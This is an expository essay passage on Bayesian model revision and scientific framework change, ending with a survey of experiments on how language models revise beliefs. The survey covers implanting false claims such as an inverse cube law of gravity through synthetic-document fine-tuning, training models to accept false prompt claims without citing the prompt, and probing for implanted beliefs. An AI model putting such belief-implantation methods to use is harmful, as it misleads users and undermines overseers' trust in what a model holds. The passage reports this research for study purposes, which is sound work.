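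A researcher can't determine whether a model fits by running every possible test. A fair coin has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of producing any particular record of 100 tosses, and for each record there is a test that only that record fails. If she can choose the test after seeing the data, she can reject any model she likes.

However, a suspicion can be much vaguer than a hypothesis. She might suspect only that the record has some pattern, and check whether a computer can compress it. For any fixed way of decoding, fewer than 2⁸¹ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible records have a description of 80 binary digits or fewer, so a fair coin has less than a 1 in 500,000 chance of producing a record that can be shortened by 20 digits or more. A suitable decoder would need far fewer digits for the alternating record, which is just "heads, tails" repeated 50 times. This check can detect many patterns she has never thought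 of. But she must choose the decoder before she sees the record, and that choice raises the same difficulty as the choice of machine in Solomonoff's theory.

A graph can also reveal a pattern that nobody was looking for, as it did for Gelman and King. The person looking at the graph judges which differences matter, but a program would need someone to specify which ones do.

The learner's assumption that the tosses are independent is functionally prior to her claims about $p$, because every test of those claims in her model relies on it. Yet the switches count against the assumption before she has an alternative to it. This seems to conflict with Putnam's view that observation can count against a framework principle only when another theory is available. Gelman and Shalizi argue that the same thing happens with large theories. They say that by the early twentieth century, Mercury's orbit,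 the photoelectric effect and the stability of matter had made it clear that something in Newtonian physics would have to change, although relativity and quantum mechanics did not yet exist. Physicists today likewise agree that general relativity and the standard theory of particles can't both be exactly right, but they have no accepted replacement.

Putnam could answer that "something would have to give" is weaker than a refutation of any one principle. A failed check refutes the model as a whole without showing which part is wrong, which is Duhem's problem with any failed prediction. The 99 switches might mean that each toss depends on the last, that the tosses are independent but someone alternates between two biased coins, or that the record keeper made up the results.

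### Trusting a wrong model less

Often a learner knows that her model is wrong and has to use it anyway. One remedy is to make her less confident by raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, known as the *learning rate*:

$$P_\eta(h \mid d) \propto P(h)\,P(d \mid h)^{\eta}.$$

With $\eta = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with a smaller value each observation counts for less. If $\eta$ were 0.01, the learner choosing between 0.3 and 0.7 would have odds of 7 to 3 after her 10,000 tosses, instead of more than 10³⁶ to 1.

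In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen fitted standard linear models, which assume that the size of the random errors is the same everywhere, to data where that size varied. As the sample grew, the posterior favoured ever more complicated models. Their method, SafeBayes, learns $\eta$ from the data and tends to choose a small value when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate. They describe its results on their data as "quite encouraging".

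Lowering the learning rate does not help a learner find the missing hypothesis. If the learner with the alternating coin uses $\eta = 0.1$, her 100 tosses count as 10. She becomes less confident that $p$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, with the probability falling from 96% to about 51%, but she still gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss.

"Infra-Bayesianism", a series of essays that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began in 2020, proposes a different remedy. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to everything the learner might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, which lets it describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis might state that every second coin toss differs from the one before it, and imply nothing about the others. If it is true, the learner can predict half of the tosses perfectly,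 however complicated the rest may be. To make decisions, the learner chooses the plan with the best worst-case expected result across the distributions in the set.

A partial hypothesis is easier to get right than a complete one, so misspecification becomes less likely. But someone still has to supply the learner with at least one partial hypothesis that is true. Planning for the worst case can also make the learner more cautious than the situation requires.

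### Theories nobody has thought of

After counting the switches, the learner with the alternating coin will probably think of a better model, in which each toss differs from the last with an unknown chance $s$. With a flat prior on $s$, this model gives her record a probability of

$$\tfrac12\int_0^1 s^{99}\,ds = \tfrac{1}{200},$$

about 5 × 10²⁸ times the probability that it had under independence. If she had given the new model a probability of one in a trillion beforehand, it would now be practically certain. But she had not thought of it and gave it no probability at all, so Bayes' rule cannot raise it.

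John Earman called this the problem of new theories in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992). The usual proposal is to reserve some probability for a *catch-all* hypothesis, "none of the above", and to transfer part of it to each new theory when someone states it. Henderson and colleagues point out that no principle determines how much to reserve or transfer.

It is also unclear what the catch-all predicts. Suppose an astronomer gives Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the catch-all 0.1, and then observes something that had a probability of 0.01 on Newton's theory. The probability of Newton's theory rises to 0.99 if she guesses that the observation had a probability of 0.001 on the catch-all, but falls to 0.47 if she guesses 0.1. Either way, she is guessing the average prediction of theories she can't describe. Gelman and Shalizi cite work by Branden Fitelson and Neil Thomason to argue that the catch-all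 would generally have a substantial effect even if one could calculate it.

Earman gave up on a Bayesian solution and suggested that scientists redistribute their probabilities by "persuasions rather than proof". Donald Gillies concluded in 2001 that Bayesian methods are valid only if the set of theories is fixed in advance. He thought it would waste time to begin every investigation by listing all the strange hypotheses that might matter.

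Henderson and colleagues reply that a learner doesn't need a list of theories if she has a rule for generating them. In their medical schema, behaviours cause diseases and diseases cause symptoms. The rule gives networks with more diseases a lower prior probability. It also sets one probability for a link from any behaviour to any disease, and another for a link from any disease to any symptom. Every network therefore has a definite prior probability before anyone considers it.

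Suppose there are 4 behaviours, 5 diseases and 10 symptoms, that the chance of each permitted link is 0.2, and that the probability of having $N$ diseases is proportional to $1/N^2$. A doctor now considers adding a sixth disease, caused only by factory work and causing only chest pain. Compared with the network she has, the larger one starts with a relative probability of

$$\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^2 \times (0.2 \times 0.8^3) \times (0.2 \times 0.8^9) \approx 0.0019.$$

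If her patients' records are 10,000 times as likely with the new disease as without it, the final odds are about 19 to 1 in its favour. She has then discovered a disease that nobody had listed, and has followed Bayes' rule at every step.

A computer can approximate the Bayesian answer without examining most of the possible networks. It can repeatedly make a small random change to the current network, compare the result with the original, and use a partly random rule to decide whether to keep the change. Henderson and colleagues suggest this as a metaphor for scientific discovery, since each step may look arbitrary even though the process as a whole approximates the Bayesian answer.

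The reply works only for theories that the rule can generate, which is why Henderson and colleagues claim to explain only weak revolutions. Suppose chest pain itself makes patients sleep badly. The doctor's schema doesn't let one symptom cause another, so she would have to attribute the connection to a disease that causes both. With enough patients, she might become very confident that this disease exists. The failure of a flexible hierarchy can go unnoticed because the hierarchy can always produce another hypothesis that fits fairly well.

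Gelman and Shalizi doubt that the idea works even for real scientific theories. If scientists now give a theory a positive probability by Bayes' rule, they must always have given it one, even before anyone had stated it, which Gelman and Shalizi consider a remarkable form of Platonism. The criticism doesn't apply to a program with an explicit rule. It is stronger against claims about past scientists, because nobody can write down the rule they used.

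### Can it be rational to change frameworks?

If the new theory lies outside the old hierarchy, it is hard to say what would make accepting it reasonable. Kuhn held that successive paradigms are *incommensurable*, or without a common measure. They differ about which problems matter, what counts as a solution and what the central terms mean. For example, mass is conserved in Newton's physics but can be converted into energy in Einstein's. Kuhn compared the change of paradigm to suddenly seeing a drawing of a duck as a rabbit. He didn't think scientists who kept the old paradigm were irrational, because they could always explain away its failures.

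Something similar happens on a small scale in statistics. Gelman and Shalizi describe a model of American voting with a line for each state that relates income to support for the Republicans. They coded income from −2 to 2, so a line's intercept, its height at 0, is the support among people with middle incomes. If all the lines have the same slope, the difference between two intercepts is the gap between two states at every income. If the slopes can differ, two states might have the lines $0.5 + 0.1x$ and $0 + 0.4x$, where $x$ is income. The first state is more Republican at middle incomes, but the second is more Republican at $x = 2$, where the heights are 0.7 and 0.8. The intercept is defined the same way in both models, but when the slopes differ it no longer measures how Republican a state is overall.

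Nobody thinks this makes the choice between the two models irrational, because both make predictions about the same survey answers. Gelman and Shalizi add that historical studies have made Kuhn's sharp division between normal and revolutionary periods hard to maintain. They think science has revolutions of every size, including some that take a few minutes while a person works on a problem. They limit the comparison between model changes and Kuhn's revolutions, since Kuhn would have regarded most changes of statistical model as ordinary work within one paradigm.

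Friedman's answer to Kuhn is that new frameworks grow out of old ones. After the change, scientists can recover the old framework as an approximation. For example, Newton's and Einstein's formulas for kinetic energy differ greatly at 60% of the speed of light, but at 10% they give $0.00500\,mc^2$ and $0.00504\,mc^2$. Before the change, the old framework supplies the problems, facts and concepts that lead to the new one. *Relativizing the A Priori By Way of Reflective Judgement* (Vaccarino Bremner, 2023) cites Friedman's point that Einstein started from facts physicists already accepted and problems they already recognised. Friedman therefore describes the change as a "continuous transformation".

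Kuhn had already objected to the first part of this, arguing that the approximate formula derived from Einstein's theory is still about Einstein's mass, so it is not really Newton's law. He may be right about the meaning of "mass", but astronomers can compare the theories without settling that question. Both predict where Mercury will appear in the sky at a given time, and supporters of either theory can check. The comparison is harder when the disagreement is also about how telescopes and clocks work. Friedman then has to rely on Reichenbach's observation that the old principles hold well enough inside the instruments.

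Vaccarino Bremner raises a different problem for Friedman's account. If constitutive principles determine what scientists can conceive, scientists who hold them should be unable to conceive of replacing them. Friedman needs these principles to be both fixed foundations and constantly developing. He adds *regulative* principles, ideals such as a single unified science, that guide research though nobody fully achieves them. But these ideals make the current foundations look incomplete, and Kant allowed them no direct part in producing knowledge.

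Her proposal draws on a distinction from Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment*. *Determining* judgement applies a given rule to a case, while *reflective* judgement looks for a new rule when no available one covers the case. People adopt a principle provisionally to guide the search, then use determining judgement to confirm it. Kant gives a similar example in an earlier book, in which astronomers take the planets' paths to be circles, find deviations, look for a single rule that covers all the paths, and eventually arrive at gravitation as their common cause. She applies the same idea to Einstein, who, according to the philosopher Thomas Ryckman, was guided by the ideal of a physics with no fixed background of space and time, although his theory did not fully achieve it.

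This explains how a principle can shape a theory before anyone has good evidence for it. A scientist need only think the principle worth trying, so she can adopt it without abandoning her present framework. The proposal helps much less with choosing a principle. Many provisional rules would cover the planets' deviations. Kant's preference for unity excludes a rule with a separate clause for every planet, but it doesn't select gravitation. For the alternating coin, reflective judgement would be whatever leads the learner to think of counting switches, but she can't learn how to exercise that ability from its name.

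### Goals defined in the old states

A new framework can also leave a learner unsure what she wants. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal is defined by the states of its world model. For instance, its programmers might tell it to keep a region at a certain temperature, which they define by the motion of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, the states of its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, and the goal would no longer have a definite meaning.

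De Blanc looks for a way to translate the new states into the old ones, so that the agent can value a new state by the old states it corresponds to. The goal could also be defined by what the agent observes, since its sensors stay the same. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent usually care about its effects on the world, and a sensor reading is only a stand-in for those.

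In his example, the agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells.

Let $T_0^x$ contain the probabilities of moving between the old cells after action $x$, and let $A_0$ contain the probabilities of what the agent sees in each old cell. $T_1^x$ and $A_1$ are the same for the new cells. De Blanc looks for a translation $Q$ from new cells to old ones and a translation $R$ back again. Both can be uncertain, so a cell may correspond to several others with different probabilities. He chooses them to make the following sum as small as possible:

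$$\sum_x \Big[D\big(T_1^x \,\|\, R\,T_0^x\,Q\big) + D\big(T_0^x \,\|\, Q\,T_1^x\,R\big)\Big] + D\big(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 Q\big) + D\big(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 R\big).$$

Here $D$ is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the starting cells. The first term is small if the agent can predict the result of an action in the new corridor by translating its position into the old one, predicting there, and translating back. The second term is small if the same works in the other direction, and the last two are small if the models predict similar observations.

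A computer search gave this translation:

| New cell | Old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The fifth new cell corresponds to the old right end, so the agent should stand there, as most people would expect. The translation is imperfect, though. Moving right from the third new cell takes the agent to the fourth, but translating that move into the old corridor and back with de Blanc's numbers gives this result a probability of only 0.36.

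De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. His search found several different solutions, and he reports the best of ten runs. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors, actions and time steps stay the same, so it doesn't yet cover his opening example, the move from atoms to quantum physics.

Even in the corridor, the result looks natural partly because the goal was at an end, which the agent can see. If the goal had been the third of the four old cells, de Blanc's translation would give the fourth new cell a value of 1 and the third about 0.5, so the agent would go to the fourth. That is right if the programmer wanted it next to the right end, and wrong if she wanted it two steps from the left end. These were the same cell in the old corridor, so she had no reason to say which she meant.

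## How trained neural networks revise basic assumptions

De Blanc's agent had a new model of its corridor ready because its programmer supplied one. People have tried several ways to bring about such a change in a trained neural network. They can put new evidence in the network's prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged, or they can change the weights by editing them directly or fine-tuning the network on new text. They can also train another network on different data and compare the two.

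When a trained network changes its answer, the change may depend only on the prompt, in which case the old answer will return once the prompt is removed. The network may instead have replaced one stored fact with another. If it has revised a framework assumption, it should also treat evidence about other claims differently.

Suppose a planet has two moons in circular orbits, one four times as far out as the other. Under Newton's law of gravitation, the outer moon takes $4^{3/2} = 8$ times as long to complete an orbit. If gravity weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square, it would take $4^2 = 16$ times as long. A network can store and repeat the sentence "gravity follows an inverse cube law". A network that relies on that law should also treat a measured ratio of 8 as a sign of a bad measurement or an unseen body.

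### Learning a rule from the prompt

Transformers can learn a task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call *in-context learning*. Raventós and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested how this ability depends on earlier training. They trained transformers to predict the outputs in sequences of inputs and outputs, where each sequence was generated by one linear rule with some noise. They varied the number of different rules and kept the total number of sequences the same.

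The errors of networks trained on up to about 64 rules closely matched those of a Bayesian learner that considers only the rules in the training data. These networks did very well on those rules but could not learn new ones from the prompt, while networks trained on far more rules could. For small transformers, the change came at about $2^{11.5}$ (roughly 2,900) rules. Above that number, training went much as it did with an unlimited supply of rules.

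A simple case shows why examples in the prompt could not help the first group. Suppose every rule has the form $y = wx$, the noise has a variance of 0.25, and the training data contained only $w = 1$ and $w = -1$. The prompt then pairs an input of 1 with an output of 3, and an input of 2 with an output of 6. A learner that considers only the old rules becomes practically certain that $w = 1$, with odds of about 10⁵² to 1, and predicts 3 for an input of 3. A learner whose prior for $w$ is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 estimates

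$$w \approx \frac{1 \times 3 + 2 \times 6}{1^2 + 2^2 + 0.25} \approx 2.86$$

and predicts 8.6, which is close to 9.

The restricted learner is misspecified, so more examples in the prompt would not help it. In these networks, the weights fix which rules are possible, and the examples only narrow them down. The wider assumption came from training on many rules, much as Kemp and colleagues' learner learned from earlier bags what to expect of a new one. Above the threshold, the networks departed from the best Bayesian answer for their training data because they allowed for rules that the data did not contain.

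In "In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally" (2025), Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues explain a network's behavior by modeling its predictions as a weighted average of two Bayesian predictors. One has memorized the training tasks, and the other covers the whole family from which the tasks came. Each predictor's weight depends on how well it fits the training data and how complex it is. The memorizing predictor fits better but is more complex, because the network has to store every task. Its advantage in fit accumulates during training, so a network may first generalize and later switch to memorizing. For example, if doubling the number of tasks doubles the storage needed and halves the advantage per example, the switch comes after four times as much training. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the time to the switch grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

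Their model has the same form as the hierarchical Bayesian models of science, with the two predictors as rival frameworks. It describes the clearest case here of a single network changing what it treats as possible. But the change happens over many weight updates during training, and in this case it narrows the network's hypothesis space. The model fits the network's behaviour without using its weights, so it doesn't show whether anything inside the network corresponds to the two predictors.

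Both studies used small transformers and artificial tasks. Repeating them directly on a large language model would require a complete list of the tasks in its training data, and nobody can write one for text from the whole web.

### What an edit ought to change

*Model editing* means changing a network's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. Peter Hase and colleagues argued in "Fundamental Problems With Model Editing" (2024) that this is a form of belief revision and inherits its unsolved problems. Suppose a network has learned that Ana studied at an engineering college, where 10% of graduates become musicians. If someone edits this to a music college, where 80% do, the network's probability that Ana is a musician should rise from 0.1 to 0.8. But if the network has also learned that she designs bridges for a living, the probability should barely change. Judging the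 edit therefore requires knowing what else the network has learned and how strongly those claims affect each other's probability.

Hase and colleagues therefore built a partly artificial set of facts from Wikidata, a public database, for which they could calculate what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would conclude after each edit. The edited network fell short of that standard, even though the facts were ordinary ones about particular people and things rather than framework assumptions. A network's weights also contain no list of beliefs ranked by entrenchment that could be used to look up which ones to keep.

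They also questioned whether language models have beliefs to edit. A network trained on text by many writers might output a claim when it continues one writer's text and its negation when it continues another's.

### Cakes at 450 degrees and gravity by the cube

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply false claims take hold. They implanted 24 of them, one at a time, in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The claims fell into four groups:

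| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before they end | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

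They compared three methods. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and kept the best. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which alters the parts of a network associated with a particular fact. For *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they trained the network on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and similar documents in which the claim was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

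To test whether a claim had spread, the researchers gave the network tasks that depended on it indirectly. If the claim was that cakes normally bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, they might ask for smart-oven software or an estimate of what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. Prompting and fine-tuning both changed the answers, but direct editing mostly did not.

The researchers then challenged the claims. In one test, they told the network that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model generated arguments against the claim for four turns. The prompted network often abandoned the claim, so its earlier answers look like a temporary response to the prompt. The fine-tuned network usually kept the claim and sometimes produced arguments to convince the other model. Slocum and colleagues also had Qwen3-32B, a model trained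 to reason at length before it answers, reason for longer about six implanted claims, and most of the effect remained. These results are good evidence that fine-tuning replaced a stored fact and many of its consequences.

Even after fine-tuning, egregious claims were more likely to collapse when challenged, and *linear probes*, simple functions that researchers fit to a network's activations, could distinguish them from genuine knowledge. A network fine-tuned on an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. Yet when the researchers asked the network to find the errors in a passage about the law, it could identify the law as false. This differs from how a physicist revises her theory of gravity, because she would still hold the new theory when asked to proofread.

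Slocum and colleagues' results don't establish that networks protect their framework assumptions, because they grouped claims by plausibility, which is closer to entrenchment than to functional priority. "Paris is in Spain" is as obviously false as the inverse cube law of gravity, but hardly any tests of other claims depend on where Paris is. A better comparison would use equally implausible claims that differ in how much depends on them. Friedman also classifies the law of gravitation as an empirical law. To test a constitutive principle, one could implant the rule that force produces velocity rather than acceleration, and then see what the network infers about gravity from an orbit.

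The researchers had also done some of the revising themselves. The inverse cube law doesn't determine whether the Earth's year would change or some other mechanism would keep it the same. So for each false claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, and generated the documents from those paragraphs. The network was given a revised picture of the world, so it did not have to work one out from conflicting data.

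### Training a network to accept its prompt

Fine-tuning on synthetic documents requires a separate network for each claim or set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one network to accept any claim placed between special markers in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by the claim it was about. They also included some true claims so that the network would not learn to associate the markers with falsehood. They tested the network on claims not used in training.

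The main measure was the share of answers that relied on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this share was 0.09 for the original network, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Results on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B were similar. But when a user repeatedly questioned the answer, the network gave up the claim more often than networks fine-tuned on that claim alone.

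The results were good except for events dated after the training data ended. Nothing in the original network contradicted these events, but the trained network's answers often cited the prompt as their source. So even a claim that conflicts with nothing a network has learned can fail to appear in its answers as the network's own knowledge.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the network's intermediate activations, using a *Jacobian lens*, a method that estimates which words an activation is pushing the network towards. These words were prominent when the original network processed a false claim, and nearly absent in the trained one. This suggests that the trained network was not internally representing the claim as false, although the absence of such words is weaker evidence than a test of how the network uses the claim. In a further stage of training,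 they rewarded the network for not mentioning the prompt. They acknowledge that this makes their main measure harder to trust, because the network was trained to do well on it.

The network accepts each false claim only temporarily, because it was not trained on the claim and has no access to it once the prompt is gone. The habit of accepting claims between the markers, however, is stored in the weights. It applies to new claims and determines what the network treats as settled when it answers other questions. It therefore resembles a framework assumption about which sources to trust, and the network learned it from thousands of cases, like an overhypothesis. But training added this habit without replacing a rival assumption that the evidence had shown to be wrong.

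Fine-tuning can also have unintended effects. Sutradhar and Roger measured how well each network distinguished real entities from invented ones, such as Hogwarts. Networks fine-tuned on a single false claim lost much of this ability, while the network trained on thousands of claims kept most of it. Posner and colleagues propose organising a network into separate, reusable mechanisms, so that new evidence would revise only the mechanisms it concerns. That could reduce side effects, but someone or something would still have to decide which mechanism a failed prediction concerns, which is Duhem's problem.

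These experiments used open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The 2026 study tested a new method on smaller networks than the 2025 study used, so neither shows how the strongest models of 2026 would respond.

### Teaching a network to write like Ptolemy

Another way to try to change a network's framework is to fine-tune it on a whole body of old science instead of implanting one claim. De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on astronomy from before Copernicus, including works by Aristotle and Ptolemy. The network then completed old-fashioned sentences about the heavens. Another model judged whether each completion used premodern ideas, such as celestial spheres, and whether it placed the Earth at rest in the centre (geocentric) or had the Earth move (heliocentric).

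| | Original network | After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Completions with premodern ideas | 31% | 65% |
| Geocentric completions | 8% | 16% |
| Geocentric share of the premodern completions | 24% | 24% |
| Heliocentric share of the premodern completions | 13% | 2% |

(Another count in the paper gives 35% for the first figure.) The network produced twice as many geocentric completions mainly because it wrote in a premodern way twice as often. When it did, it was no more likely to put the Earth at the centre. De Bernardis concludes that fine-tuning changed which explanatory framework the network drew on but left the link between framework and stance largely unchanged.

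The last row of the table complicates this, since the share of heliocentric completions fell by more than four fifths and vaguer completions replaced them. The network had learned to avoid describing a moving Earth when writing in this style, but not to generate arguments for a stationary one. These results fit Hase and colleagues' worry that editing may only change which writer a network imitates. The original network could already describe spheres turning round the Earth if the prompt sounded old enough, presumably without losing what it had learned of modern astronomy.

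De Bernardis also trained a much smaller network, with 110 million parameters, from scratch. He first trained it on a general collection of books from which he had tried to remove astronomy, and about 8% of its completions mentioned a moving Earth. After further training on premodern astronomy, this fell to about 6%, and geocentric completions also fell, from 3.3% to 1.9%. The network may have picked up the idea of a moving Earth from its training text, which is a simpler explanation than that it combined old ideas in a new way. The general collection included fairly recent books, and a keyword filter can miss a passing reference. The idea also appears in premodern writing. Aristotle reported the Pythagoreans' view that the Earth circles a central fire, and Ptolemy considered a rotating Earth before rejecting it. Most of the small network's completions were only partly coherent. Neither network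 received any later evidence, so the experiment did not test whether evidence could move a network from one system to the other.

### Removing the answer from the training data

A language model that explains why Newtonian physics was replaced may only be repeating histories of physics from its training data. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small test of this. Researchers showed an open 20-billion-parameter model pairs of explanations, such as Einstein's account of mass and Lorentz's aether-based account, and asked which was the reinterpretation. The model was right 87% of the time when the descriptions kept their usual names, but only 48% of the time, no better than chance, when the researchers replaced the names. The exception was relativity, which the model got right every time under both conditions because one of relativity's formulas is recognisable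 whatever the symbols are.

The model may have recognised famous episodes, but the names must also have given it some other clue. It also scored 83% on two invented cases when they had names, and it can't have read their history.

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments* that asking a modern model to use an earlier knowledge cutoff does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is connected to the question only through cause and effect. The alternative is to train a network from scratch on old text. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a demanding version of this suggested by Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. A system would be given everything people knew before 1911 and tested on whether it could produce general relativity by itself.

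Even this test would give the system much of the new framework. Einstein had published an early form of the equivalence principle in 1907, and mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces in the nineteenth century. Friedman counts both among the constitutive principles of general relativity. The system would have to see that they belonged together, a great achievement, but it would not have to invent either. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes supplying only observations from before relativity and some consistency requirements.

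Several such networks now exist. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. They compared it with other historical models by asking each model about events before and after its cutoff. The figures below are for versions that can answer questions, and an answer counts only if it gives the right year and some correct information about the event.

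| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% |

The last column is only weak evidence that the training data excluded later events. TypewriterLM recalled only about one in sixteen events from before its cutoff. If a tenth of the later events had slipped into its training data and it recalled those equally well, the last column would still show only 0.6%. Luo and colleagues did find later material, tracing answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to journals that began before 1913 and continued long afterwards. Library records had dated these journals by their first year, so later issues were included. Talkie also showed knowledge from after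 its cutoff by correctly naming the American president of 1936.

A cutoff can also remove too much. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840. Accounts of events became increasingly hard for the model to predict well before that date, because the court chronicles in its training data ended in 1820 and the next ones, compiled in 1856, fell after the cutoff. In a test of scientific discovery, the missing years could be those when the troublesome observations accumulated.

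GPT-1900, part of a project called Machina Mirabilis, comes closest to the experiment that matters here. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the published description of one version, reports that the developer used rewards to train the network to take evidence about the photoelectric effect, the radiation from hot bodies or radioactive decay and work out why nineteenth-century physics failed to explain it. This version scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and a later one did better.

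The score is hard to interpret as a measure of discovery. According to another of the project's descriptions, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model "includes some post-1900 data", and the developer also trained a cleaner one. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* mentions additional training on physics texts from before 1905. That cutoff excludes Einstein's 1905 papers but not Max Planck's 1900 work on radiation from hot bodies, which introduced the quantum. Luo and colleagues add that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers written freely by modern language models, which could carry modern ways of thinking even if they mention no modern physics. For TypewriterLM, they avoided this by limiting each answer to words from an old source passage and a short list of common words.

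Failures would also be hard to interpret. TypewriterLM answered 43% of a set of easy school science questions correctly, while Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, answered 77%. If a network that struggles with school science fails to find relativity, we learn little about whether its framework held it back. Part of the gap comes from the wording of the questions. When Luo and colleagues rewrote another test in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. Larger historical models would help, and the makers of Talkie announced in *Introducing talkie* that they were training one.

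Another problem with the task is that GPT-1900 only had to explain why the old physics failed. It did not have to decide whether the physics was at fault, which was the difficult part for physicists at the time, as the cases of Uranus and Mercury show. A fairer test would mix the historical evidence with invented cases in which Newton's laws are right and an unseen planet causes the anomaly, without telling the network which is which. If the network gave up Newton's laws in both, it would have learned only to reject the old physics whenever it sees a puzzle.
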